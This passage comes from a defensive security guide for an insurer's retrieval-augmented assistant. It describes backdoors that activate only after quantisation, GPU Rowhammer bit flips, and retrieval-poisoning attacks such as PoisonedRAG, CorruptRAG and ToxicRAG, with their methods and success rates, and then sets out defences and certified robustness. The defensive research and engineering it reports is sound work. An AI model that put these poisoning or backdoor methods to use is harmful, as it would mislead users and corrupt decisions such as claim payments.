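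These checks don't help if the same person can alter a model and sign it. The insurer already requires a second engineer to approve each change to the model file. It could also give the server that answers questions read-only access to the file, and keep the signing key on a separate machine. An intruder with full control of the server could still switch off the check, so another machine should also compare the hashes from time to time. Given the results by Wang and colleagues, the insurer shouldn't assume that an intruder who can write to the file lacks the skill to plant a backdoor.

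A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these exact files but, like a matching hash, it doesn't prove that the model was clean. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT with its own key after editing it. The insurer can still use the signature to identify whom to hold responsible and to rule out later changes by anyone without the key.

A buyer also can't easily check how the publisher made the model. Huynh and Hardouin point out that repeating the training would usually cost too much, and that randomness in the hardware and software would prevent it from producing identical parameters anyway. They were developing a product, AICert, to link a model cryptographically to its data and code, so they had a commercial interest in the problem. Even if that link were perfect, the buyer would still have to judge whether the data contained poison.

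### Models that misbehave only after compression

Companies often compress a model before using it. Quantisation does this by rounding each parameter to store it in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter but 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on a cheaper graphics card.

Rounding a model's parameters to compress it lets an attacker hide a backdoor that appears only after compression. If a method rounds to the nearest 0.1, then 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-size models turn into the same compressed model. An attacker can look for a full-size model that behaves well but whose compressed version contains a backdoor. The publisher's file will then pass the insurer's tests, but the version that handlers use will be harmful.

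The insurer is still at risk if it does the compression itself, because the attacker can design the model for a popular compression method. The insurer has to repeat its backdoor scan and trial runs on the compressed file, using the software that will run it in daily use. It should also compare the original and compressed versions' answers to the same questions. Small differences are normal, but the compressed version shouldn't favour a particular garage if the original does not. Like fine-tuning, compression produces new files, so the insurer should sign them after these tests. If it switches compression methods, it needs to test again.

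### Bit flips in graphics memory

A server copies the model's parameters from disk into a graphics card's memory to answer questions, and an attacker may be able to change them there. The memory stores bits as electric charge in rows of cells. In an attack called Rowhammer, the attacker rapidly and repeatedly reads one row, which can make charge leak from the rows beside it until a 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse.

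*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it on a separate graphics card. The researchers flipped eight bits on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and tried four of these flips on five image-recognition models that stored their parameters in 16 bits. Two of the flips hit the bit that most affects a parameter's size. Changing this bit from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary parameter by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. A single such flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.1%, and the average over the five models from 71% to about 0.1%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour. The other two flips hit less important bits and made almost no difference.

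The attacker had to run programs on the same card as the victim, which is possible when a cloud provider lets customers take turns using it. The researchers had switched off error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair a single flipped bit. They found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080. An owner would soon notice the sabotage shown in the experiment, which did not include language models. Planting a particular false fact would require more control over which bits flip.

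ECC stopped the 2025 attack, but it is no longer a sufficient defence on the A6000. It used 6.5% of the card's memory, about 3 gigabytes, and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more intensive way to read the rows, which caused about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on an A6000 without ECC, compared with 16 in the earlier work. At that rate, several flips sometimes fall within the same 16 bytes. ECC on this card can repair one such flip and detect two, but three can look like one, in which case ECC may change the wrong bit.

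With ECC on, the attack crashed the A6000 about once an hour. The researchers also used it to gain full control of the host computer, from which an attacker could change the model file and the software that verifies it. They found bit flips on three related cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, but could not turn on ECC for these because the cards belonged to a cloud provider. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* therefore overstates the result by reporting a successful takeover of all four cards with ECC enabled. The researchers found no bit flips on the newer cards or other memory types they tried.

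NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now as one of several measures. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a notice to research computing centres, lists the others, including monitoring memory errors and unexpected resets, reviewing who shares each card, and turning on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory the card can reach. The IOMMU blocks or limits most of the demonstrated takeovers, but Lin and colleagues got past it with one rare triple bit flip that ECC had corrected wrongly.

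The insurer's most effective precaution is to rent or buy a whole card and run only its own programs on it, so that no stranger can read the memory rows. If it has to share, it should ask the provider for a card that keeps each customer's data in a separate part of the memory. It should also ask the running model a fixed set of questions every day and compare the answers with saved ones. A hash check would miss a bit flipped in memory because the file on the disk hasn't changed, and for the same reason reloading the model from that file repairs the damage.

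## Deciding what may enter a retrieval collection

An attacker who can't alter a model's file or memory may still be able to add a document to the collection it searches. A garage can add one to the insurer's collection by sending an invoice. The planted document only has to outrank the few passages on the same subject, not all 500,000 in the collection.

### How a few passages control an answer

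Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker picks M questions and a wrong answer aᵢ for each question qᵢ, then looks for the set of planted passages Γ that achieves

maximum over Γ of (1/M) × Σᵢ 1[F(qᵢ, R(qᵢ, D ∪ Γ), P) = aᵢ]

As before, D is the collection, R returns the k most similar passages, F is the language model and P is the developer's instructions. D ∪ Γ is the collection with the planted passages added. 1[…] equals 1 if the system gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, so the whole expression is the attack success rate.

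An attacker who can see neither the collection nor the model can't solve this directly. Zou and colleagues therefore replaced it with two conditions for each planted passage:

- The retrieval condition: the passage is similar enough to the question to be among the k that the search returns.
- The generation condition: the model gives the wrong answer when this passage is the only one it reads.

These can conflict. A passage identical to the question would rank very high but contain no answer. The researchers therefore joined two texts, S for retrieval and I for generation. A language model wrote I, a false statement of about 30 words, and usually needed no more than three attempts. For S, an attacker who knows nothing about the encoder can simply copy the question. An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can search for a better text:

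S = the text S′ that maximises σ(E(q), E(S′ + I))

where E is the encoder, σ measures similarity and the plus sign joins the two texts.

The main test used Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. The researchers planted five passages per question, and the system retrieved five. The results for Google's PaLM 2 show that an attacker generally needs both parts:

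| Text in the planted passages | Share of planted passages retrieved | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both | 96% | 97% |

On HotpotQA, whose questions require the system to combine facts, the false statement alone succeeded every time because the search nearly always found it.

Five passages are about 0.0002% of this collection. A larger collection gave little protection, as with backdoors in training data. The attack still succeeded on 95% of the same questions when the researchers used 21 million Wikipedia passages. They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of LLaMA-2 and three of Vicuna. Across all eight models and three question sets, the version of the attack that copies the question succeeded 88% to 99% of the time. A program counted these successes by looking for the wrong answer in the response.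 When the researchers read GPT-4's answers to Natural Questions themselves, they counted 92% as successes, while the program counted 97%.

### When one document is enough

This set-up favoured the attacker. The model was given five passages per question and the attacker had planted five, so almost all of what it read was poisoned. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that PoisonedRAG works only if the planted passages outnumber the correct ones, which takes more effort and is easier to notice. When they limited the attack to one passage per question, its success rate fell to between 52% and 83%. When they also gave the model extra correct passages, the rate on Natural Questions fell from 69% to 14%.

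The CorruptRAG attack needs only one poisoned passage, not a majority of those retrieved. The passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the wrong answer as the latest information. The attack succeeded between 84% and 98% of the time on four models from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. It did about as well when the system retrieved 30 passages as when it retrieved five, and adding extra correct passages only lowered its success rate to about 80%. The model evidently doesn't just count how many passages support each answer, since one passage that gives a reason to reject the others can outweigh all of them.

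To use CorruptRAG, an attacker has to know the question and the correct answer, although anyone with access to the system can get the answer by asking. The attacker also needs a new passage for each question. The simplest version doesn't carry over to related questions, so a system that names the wrong century when asked directly may still answer a yes-or-no question about the century correctly. A second version uses a language model to rewrite the passage as ordinary prose, partly to overcome this.

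In the insurer's case, the attacker could easily guess the questions. Handlers ask what a replacement bumper for a particular car costs, and the garage that sends the invoice knows roughly the right answer.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea of a false update further. The attack uses a single document that acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and claims that several institutions now agree on the new one. It succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions and beat or matched four earlier attacks in all 12 combinations of model and question set.

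These figures are weak evidence about large collections. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and added 100 poisoned ones, one for each question, so nearly half the collection was poisoned. For MS MARCO, a set of web search questions, they indexed 9,139 clean passages, and the success rate was 61% to 63%. In a separate test they used up to 100,000 clean passages, and ToxicRAG's success varied less with the size of the collection than CorruptRAG's. All four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers tested no defences.

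### Results on newer models

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) ran five single-passage attacks on eight models, using only questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. In their own attack, also called DenialRAG, the passage states the correct answer and gives a reason to reject it. The table shows the range across three question sets for the four larger or newer models.

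| Model | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG | Injected instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 25–44% | 36–57% | 41–61% | 36–59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40–66% | 80–91% | 62–77% | 91–99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30–46% | 69–91% | 31–44% | 53–57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 35–49% | 46–60% | 48–60% | 34–43% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were easier to mislead with CorruptRAG than the older GPT-4o. No attack worked best against every model, so a system that resists one attack may fail against another. The insurer should repeat its tests whenever it changes the model.

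The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. For the same version of CorruptRAG on GPT-4o, Zhang and colleagues reported 85% to 89% and Zhurekbay and colleagues found 36% to 57%, although both planted one passage, retrieved five and used the same encoder. The later figures may even be too high, because they include any response that contains the wrong answer, including one that mentions it only to reject it.

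Models that reason better may be more vulnerable to some poisoning attacks. *InceptionRAG* (2026) splits false evidence between linked documents, so the model has to combine them to reach the wrong answer. On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88% of the time on Gemini Flash but 46% on the much smaller Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect the documents. This matches the earlier finding that models better at reasoning over knowledge graphs were easier to mislead.

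Safety training seems to make a difference when the planted text is dangerous as well as false. It does not help a model reject a false repair price, because the price is not dangerous. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) gave five models documents containing harmful technical advice, such as how to switch off a login check. GPT-5.3 repeated usable instructions in 7 of 15 cases and Llama 4 in 14 of 15.

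### Rerankers and keyword search

Many commercial systems search in two stages. The encoder finds perhaps 100 candidates, and a reranker, a second model that reads the question and each candidate together, selects the best few. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, found that reranking, which is meant to improve relevance, also stops many attacks. They trained a reranker on 1,000 clean examples from the same subject area. Before reranking, they also added the question to the end of every candidate, so that passages already containing a copy of it no longer had an advantage.

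| Attack on Natural Questions | Without reranker | With reranker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| CorruptRAG, simple version | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten as prose | 85.0% | 27.2% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |

The reranker also raised accuracy on clean data, from 33.4% to 37.4%. As a defense, it worked best against crude text, such as a question placed awkwardly before an unrelated sentence. A reranker can detect that mismatch, but it cannot check whether a fact such as a price is correct.

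Yang and colleagues then wrote poisoned passages to target the reranker. Without access to its parameters, they had a language model write a focused, confident paragraph that stated the wrong answer at the start, and this attack succeeded 63.0% of the time. With access, they also changed about five characters per passage to raise its rank, which increased the success rate to 72.2%. With only one such passage per question, the attack succeeded 58.6% of the time. On HotpotQA, passages tuned to one reranker still succeeded 65.8% of the time against another, so keeping the reranker secret would give limited protection.

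Combining the embedding search with an ordinary keyword search has a similar effect. Thornton scored each document as

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score

with both scores scaled from 0 to 1. The attack used two documents that had to appear together in the top five. It managed this in 19 of 50 attempts against embedding search alone and in none against the combined search, for values of α between 0.3 and 0.7. When the attacker optimised the documents for both kinds of search, between 20% and 44% of attempts succeeded. That test used a sample of only 2,000 documents. The initial drop to zero probably wouldn't apply to PoisonedRAG, because a passage that copies the question already contains its keywords.

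The insurer should use both measures, since they are common and inexpensive. It shouldn't rely on them to keep out a well-written invoice.

### Open-web sources and the Pravda network

An assistant that searches the web is searching a collection that anyone can add to. The best-known suspected attempt to exploit this is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are mainly meant to get this material into the text collected for AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

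In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses, and some linked to the network's articles as sources. The test doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see this material, because NewsGuard chose claims the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or openly asked for a false article.

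Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reached a different conclusion in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked websites, mostly with a warning that the source was disputed. These references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. The researchers attributed the references to these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, and saw little evidence that the network had manipulated the models.

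The two explanations overlap. A search that has to return five passages will return weak ones if it finds nothing better, whether or not anybody wrote them for a chatbot. But someone who wants to influence chatbots can look for such gaps and fill them, and would need far fewer pages than for a subject that major newspapers cover every day. The audits can't establish what the network's operators intended. For a defender, the data-void explanation is more useful because it identifies which questions are most at risk.

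The insurer could restrict its assistant to approved websites for questions that affect a payment. For other questions, it could require two sources with different owners and have the assistant say when it can't find them. The rule has to count owners because 150 sites that copy each other are effectively one source. If handlers often ask about something that hardly any site covers, such as repairing a rare car, the insurer can write its own document.

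### False relations in knowledge graphs

A false relation in a knowledge graph can affect many questions, while a false passage usually affects only one. Suppose the insurer's graph links 40 policies to a document called Standard Terms, which is linked to a 30-day appeal period. An attacker who changes the second link to 10 days changes the answer for all 40 policies. PoisonedRAG uses five false passages per question, so changing the same 40 answers that way would take 200 passages.

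GRAGPoison, one of the graph attacks in the survey by Xu and colleagues, targets relations that several questions share. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* describes two attacks on source documents. TKPA aims at chosen answers, and UKPA damages answers across the whole graph. LogicPoison targets the connections the system follows from one fact to the next.

These attacks don't show that a graph is easier to poison than ordinary text. The master's thesis *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) compared the two on one system, LightRAG, an open-source program that searches both text passages and a graph it builds from them. He loaded it with official guidance on UK building regulations, wrote 150 questions and recorded ten predictions before running the first attack. Building regulations suit such a test because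 a wrong staircase width or fire-resistance period is easy to score and could endanger people.

With five planted items per question, text poisoning succeeded on 33 questions (22%) and graph poisoning on 22 (about 15%). He had predicted that the graph would be the easier target. Both rates are far below PoisonedRAG's 97%, partly because the scoring was stricter. An attack counted only if the answer contained the attacker's value, left out the correct one and was not a refusal. The search always returned the poison, even when He planted only one passage, so the low rates reflect how the model used the evidence. The wrong answers were worded no less confidently than the right ones. Poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points but the share of strongly worded answers by only 4.3.

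He then tested three defences in every combination. The first removed retrieved passages from documents not on an approved list, the second checked the graph's relations against a table of verified values, and the third checked whether the cited evidence supported the answer. Six of the seven combinations met the target for a low attack success rate. Those that included the third defence met it by refusing to answer 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and they lowered accuracy on the clean collection by up to 74 points. The approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the main configuration, but a variant that handled the graph differently lost 32 points.

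The approved list also failed to keep out some unapproved text. In a second experiment, He left a genuine amendment off the list. The filter removed the amendment's passages, but its wording still reached the model for 14 of the 16 questions on which He could measure this. LightRAG had already copied the text into its descriptions of the things and relations in the graph, without recording which document the descriptions came from. Poisoned text reached the model the same way. A company that builds a graph should therefore approve documents before indexing them, because a filter at search time may miss the copies.

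The thesis covers one program, one language model and a small collection of 850 passages, so its low attack rates may not apply elsewhere. The missing record of where text came from could affect any graph builder that merges text from several documents into one description.

### Why fluent false text passes the filters

Filters that look for unusual text catch the strings of random characters that early attacks produced, but a language model can now write poison that reads like an encyclopedia. Yang and colleagues measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is, and found that their planted passages averaged 55 on Natural Questions and the clean ones 32. The two groups overlap so much that any cut-off would either miss many planted passages or block many clean ones. Zou's team had the same difficulty with PoisonedRAG. Removing identical passages didn't help either, because the language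 model worded each one differently.

False positives also do more harm here than in training data. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of clean passages would flag about 25,000 of the insurer's, and the insurer can't delete them all because some state what its policies cover.

Using a language model to detect poisoned text works well only when the text contains obvious commands. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, such a detector caught 95% of injected instructions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's passages, and in the CorruptRAG test it wrongly flagged 20% of the clean material. CorruptRAG's passages read like the genuine corrections that a well-run collection regularly receives.

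Poisoned documents can also be harder to spot in a specialised collection on the same subject. Thornton planted documents about bypassing security in a collection of Wikipedia articles and in one of questions and answers about computer security. In the Wikipedia collection, they stood out because the search returned them even for harmless questions. In the security collection, many went unnoticed until somebody asked the targeted question, because words such as "bypass" and "injection" are common there. A false bumper price would be just as hard to notice among 50,000 genuine prices.

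Xu and colleagues recommend that defences rely less on spotting odd wording and more on where a document came from, how it behaves across many questions and how much it changes the answers. An admission process can check all three.

### Who may add what

Researchers have paid little attention to controlling what enters a collection. Xu and colleagues counted 42 attacks that start in the stored knowledge and only 4 defences that work there. Two of the four trace poison after an attack, and a later section covers them. The other two are D-RAG, which controls access and records where documents came from, and Proof-Carrying Answers, which cryptographically links an answer to the origin of its evidence. Experts chose nearly all of the survey's 135 papers from 552 eligible ones, so another selection would give somewhat different numbers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a review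 of 152 papers by Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also shows the imbalance, with data poisoning attacks as the largest category at 28.4%. Companies have long used upload permissions and document approval, which rarely lead to research papers, so practice may be less one-sided than the research.

The insurer can begin by authenticating its sources. He advises organisations to admit documents, including official amendments, only through an authenticated and logged process before indexing. The insurer's indexing program should therefore stop copying whatever appears in the shared folders. Employees would have to submit files under their own names, and the program would accept only files that match a list of approved documents and their hashes. The price vendor should sign its feed so that an intruder on the network can't replace it.

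An invoice authenticated as coming from the garage can still be false, so the insurer should also limit which questions each source can influence. It could search a customer's claim file only when a handler is working on that claim, which would stop a false invoice from affecting other customers. Handlers could then no longer look up similar past claims unless someone checked the useful facts and copied them into a separate document.

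| Source | Who may submit | Check before indexing | Questions it may influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy documents | Legal department | A second lawyer approves the text and the version it replaces | All questions about that policy |
| Shared folders | Named employees | The owner of the subject approves the file | Questions on that subject |
| Price feed | Vendor, with a signature | A buyer checks unusually large changes | Repair prices |
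| Claim files | Customers, garages and others | Virus scan and removal of hidden text | That claim only |

Review takes time, so how much a passage gets should depend on the harm it could do if it's wrong. Suppose employees submit 1,000 passages a day. At one minute each, reading them all would take nearly 17 hours. If 6% mention a price, a deadline, an exclusion or a bank account, reading just those would take an hour. The organization should select passages by what they say rather than by the type of document, since even a canteen menu can contain a sentence about appeal deadlines. Reviewers should check these statements against the original source, because attackers write their text to be plausible and a false statement may not look wrong.

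### Testing a document before it counts

New documents can wait in quarantine, a separate index that the assistant doesn't use for real answers. The insurer could keep a list of 300 questions whose wrong answers would be costly, each with an approved answer, and process every new document in four steps:

1. Split the document into passages and compute their embeddings as usual.
2. Find every listed question for which a new passage would be among the five retrieved.
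3. Answer those questions with and without the new document.
4. Send the document to a reviewer if an answer changes, and release it if none does and no other check objects.

For 1,000 passages a day, the second step takes 300,000 embedding comparisons, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Only the third step needs the language model. That step would catch a CorruptRAG passage aimed at a listed question because the passage works by changing the answer. It would also stop every genuine change, which is appropriate because somebody should confirm that an appeal deadline has moved from 30 days to 10.

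The test can't detect poison aimed at a question outside the list. It also misses documents that the search returns only when the question contains a trigger, and linked documents that arrive on different days and look harmless on their own. The insurer can catch more of these linked documents by retesting the whole collection every week. An attacker who learns the 300 questions can avoid them, so the insurer should restrict access to the list and regularly replace some of it.

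A two-day delay hardly matters for a training manual, but an out-of-date repair price leads to wrong payments. The insurer could release the price feed immediately, except for prices that have changed by more than 15%. A patient attacker could stay under that limit and still nearly double a price with five increases of 14%, so the check should also compare each price with the one from a year ago.

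### Versions and origins

CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both imitate an update, so the insurer needs a reliable way to recognise a real one. It should keep every version of a document, with its start date, its approver and the version it replaces. Only the owner of a document should be able to mark it as out of date. If a file in a shared folder says that the legal department has shortened the appeal period, the system should treat this as a claim about the policy and leave the policy unchanged. The search should return only the version in force on the relevant date, such as the date of the accident.

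Answers should also state which version they rely on, and He recommends naming the regulation, its edition and its effective date, and having a person verify any value that affects safety. The tested system couldn't do this reliably. It failed both questions that asked which document a value belonged to. When He planted invented amendment notices, all 18 answers repeated them, often beside the correct value. Scoring only the value would miss this, but a builder might still follow the invented notice.

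When the indexing program splits a file, each passage should keep its provenance: the document's identifier and hash, the submitter's name, the date and the approval. So should everything the program derives from a passage, including summaries, translations and graph descriptions. A description that combines two documents should list both, and the system should stop using it when the insurer withdraws either one. A company whose graph builder can't do this should build the graph only from documents it has already approved.

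### Checking embeddings at entry

Embeddings allow a few further checks that cost almost nothing. The simplest, which Thornton calls semantic drift detection, measures how far a new document x lies from the average of the collection:

d(x) = 1 − cos(E(x), average embedding)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, so the score is 0 for a document whose list points in the same direction as the average. The check would give a high score to a cooking recipe in the insurer's collection but not to a false repair price, so it mainly finds misfiled documents.

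Comparing new passages with questions is more useful, because a PoisonedRAG passage that contains a copy of the question will usually match it more closely than ordinary passages do. The insurer can compare each new passage with last month's questions from handlers and flag near matches. Somebody should check these before the insurer rejects any, since a legitimate list of frequently asked questions would match too. The insurer can also look for groups of new passages that closely resemble each other and support the same unusual claim. This may reveal rewordings that a search for identical text would miss, but it can't reveal an attack that uses a single document.

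Replaying old questions during quarantine gives another signal. Thornton compares how often the search returns a document for sensitive questions and for harmless ones:

QPD = sensitive retrievals ÷ (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals)

If a new document appears for 18 questions about payments and 2 about anything else, its score is 0.9. A high score suggests somebody wrote the document to influence the answers to particular questions, and in Thornton's tests the score was the most reliable signal across both collections. But the company's real payment rules would also score close to 1, so the insurer should use the score to decide which documents a person reads first. If a document with a high score came from outside the department that sets those rules, the reviewer should ask that department to confirm it before releasing it from quarantine.

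## Answering from a collection that may contain poison

No admission process catches every poisoned passage, so the insurer should assume that a few of the ten passages its assistant retrieves for a question could be poisoned. Software can remove suspicious passages before the model reads them, stop passages from influencing one another inside the model, or have the model answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers. Most of these defences work only if genuine passages outnumber planted ones.

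### Removing suspicious passages

A filter at this stage can compare the retrieved passages with each other, so it has a chance of catching false text that looks normal on its own. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, published a filter in August 2026 that looks for passages with an unusual effect on a language model. It uses an encoder separate from the model that writes the answer. The filter records the encoder's internal state h₀ for the question alone, then its state hᵢ for the question together with passage i. The difference

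δᵢ = hᵢ − h₀

represents what the passage contributes. Passages on the same subject all shift the state in a similar way, so the filter subtracts the average shift to leave what is particular to each passage. It then finds the geometric median of these remainders, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. A few extreme values can pull an average a long way but have little effect on a geometric median. The filter scores each passage by how much its direction differs from the median's and from its nearest neighbours', and gives the model at most half of the passages.

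With one planted passage among ten, this defense cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 40% to 4% for Mistral-7B, and the average time per answer rose from 0.49 to 0.99 seconds. Without an attack, accuracy fell only from 71% to 69%, but it fell from 76% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Once four or five of the ten passages were poison, the attacker's answer became more common than the correct one.

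Quan and colleagues proved that the filter removes all planted passages if they are a minority and lie far enough from a tight group of genuine ones. An operator can't check the second condition without already knowing which passages are planted. Xu and colleagues found that defences at this stage often assume such a separation, although fluent poison may not show it. The filter also removes passages for disagreeing with the rest, whether or not they are false, so it might remove the one current price from among nine outdated ones. When Quan and colleagues tested attackers who knew the method, the attacks succeeded up to 11% of the time on HotpotQA. Those attackers couldn't query the encoder, but a real attacker could download the default one, which is a public model.

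Some filters look for planted passages that resemble each other, so they fail when there is only one. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, tested such a filter, RAGDefender, on HotpotQA with five retrieved passages. When two were poison, it reduced the attack success rate from 77% to 32%. When only one was poison, the rate was 70% with the filter and 68% without it.

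A filter can instead remove each passage in turn and see how the answer changes. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, combined this in July 2026 with an encoder that they had trained to rank false rewrites below the original passages. After the search, their system scores each passage as

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the similarity between the answers with and without passage i, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. The system discards the passage with the highest score. For five passages, this takes six runs of the model instead of one.

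When 10% of the data was poison, the trained encoder lowered the attack success rate from 10.1% to 7.2%, and the removal step lowered it to zero. The attacks were weak to begin with, and Kumar and colleagues haven't yet tested the system against PoisonedRAG. They also measured whether the right passage stayed in the top five, but not how often the final answers were correct. They acknowledge that the removal step can miss two planted passages that give the same false price, because removing either one leaves the other to support it. They have written a version that removes passages repeatedly, but have not reported results for it. A genuine passage can also get the highest score if it is the only one that contains the answer.

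An operator can also check the model's answer. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on a model's activations as the model began to produce correct and poisoned answers. The detector caught about 98% of the poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of the correct ones, in tests on older models such as Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. It needs labelled examples of attacks. It also needs access to the model's activations, so an operator who reaches the model only through a supplier's service can't use it.

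### Keeping passages apart inside the model

A language model normally reads the retrieved passages as one text. Through attention, the tokens of each passage draw on all the passages before it, so a planted passage can change how the model processes the genuine ones after it. Dekel and colleagues showed that this influence makes the correct answer less likely. They blocked it with sparse document attention, which lets a token in a passage draw only on the developer's instructions and on earlier tokens in the same passage. The question and the answer come after the passages and can still draw on all of them.

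The method requires no extra runs of the model. On Natural Questions, with Llama-8B and five retrieved passages, it reduced the success rate of a single planted passage from 41% to 17%. It helped much less against two planted passages, reducing their success rate from 52% to 39%. The model still receives every passage as it writes the answer, so planted passages that agree with each other can influence the answer. Adding RAGDefender, which is good at finding similar passages, cut the rate for two planted passages to 16%.

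Accuracy on a clean collection fell at first, because the model had not learned to read passages separately, but a short round of fine-tuning restored it. The operator must be able to change the model's attention, so the method cannot be used with models that a supplier runs. The insurer could use it because it has an open-weight model. There is no proof of how many planted passages a system using this method can withstand.

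### Answering from each passage separately

In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe RobustRAG, a system that does allow such a proof. It divides the passages into groups, by default one passage per group, and the model answers the question from each group without seeing the others. If a group contains nothing relevant, the model replies "I don't know". The software then combines the answers in a way that limits each group's influence.

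For multiple-choice questions, it can simply count votes. Suppose that ten passages give seven votes for the correct answer and one for the runner-up, and that the other two give no answer. An attacker who can replace m passages does the most damage by turning votes for the correct answer into votes for the runner-up. The correct answer then has 7 − m votes and the runner-up has 1 + m, so the winner can't change while

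7 − m > 1 + m, or 7 − 1 > 2m.

Two replacements leave the correct answer ahead by 5 to 3. Three can produce a 4–4 tie, so the guarantee ends there.

Adding passages gives an attacker less power than replacing them, because each addition pushes out the lowest-ranked passage. If the two passages without an answer rank last, three additions leave the correct answer ahead by at least 6 to 4.

The calculation also helps when the system is in use and nobody knows which passages are genuine. If the handler sees a vote of 7 to 1 and an attacker has replaced at most two of the ten passages, the original passages would have produced the same winner.

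Open questions are harder because the software has to recognise that "30 days" and "you have thirty days to appeal" are the same answer. Xiang and colleagues devised two ways to combine free text:

- **Keywords.** The software counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword and keeps the keywords that reach a threshold. The model then answers the question from these keywords alone. However often a planted passage repeats a word, it can raise that word's count by only one.
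- **Next-token probabilities.** For each token of the answer, the model calculates probabilities separately from each passage, and the software adds them up. No probability exceeds 1, so one planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the two leading tokens are too close, the system can use the token the model would choose without any passages.

### What the certificate proves

Certified robustness is a proof that an answer can't change if at most a stated amount of the input is malicious. For each test question, Xiang and colleagues calculate

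τ = the lowest value of M(r, a) over every answer r that the attacker could cause

where a is the reference answer, and M is 1 if r contains it and 0 otherwise. Nobody could test every possible planted passage, but the limits on each passage's influence leave a manageable number of outcomes. Suppose the keyword threshold is three and the attacker has one passage. A keyword that appears in three genuine answers always stays, and a keyword that appears in one or none never gets in. The attacker controls only the keywords that appear in exactly two. The software therefore runs the model on every combination of those keywords, and τ is 1 if every resulting answer is correct. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question.

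Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which τ is 1. In the 2024 tests, with one planted passage among ten, it was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions from RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news. It was 31% to 38% on open questions from RealtimeQA and 26% to 36% on Natural Questions. An ordinary RAG system has a certified accuracy of zero because nothing limits how much one passage can change its answer. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B, with a range where the two ways of combining free text differed.

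| Questions | Accuracy without an attack | Certified, one passage added | Certified, one passage replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | 81% | 71% | 59% |
| RealtimeQA, open | 62–71% | 37–38% | 23–28% |
| Natural Questions, open | 61–62% | 26–29% | 13–20% |

Each figure comes from only 100 questions because certification takes a lot of computation. Certified accuracy is a minimum, so real attacks may do much less damage. When the researchers attacked the keyword version on the open RealtimeQA questions, Mistral-7B still answered 72% correctly and gave the attacker's chosen wrong answer 15% of the time.

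The proof applies to test questions for which the researchers had clean passages and the correct answers. It doesn't certify that a particular answer given to a handler is correct.

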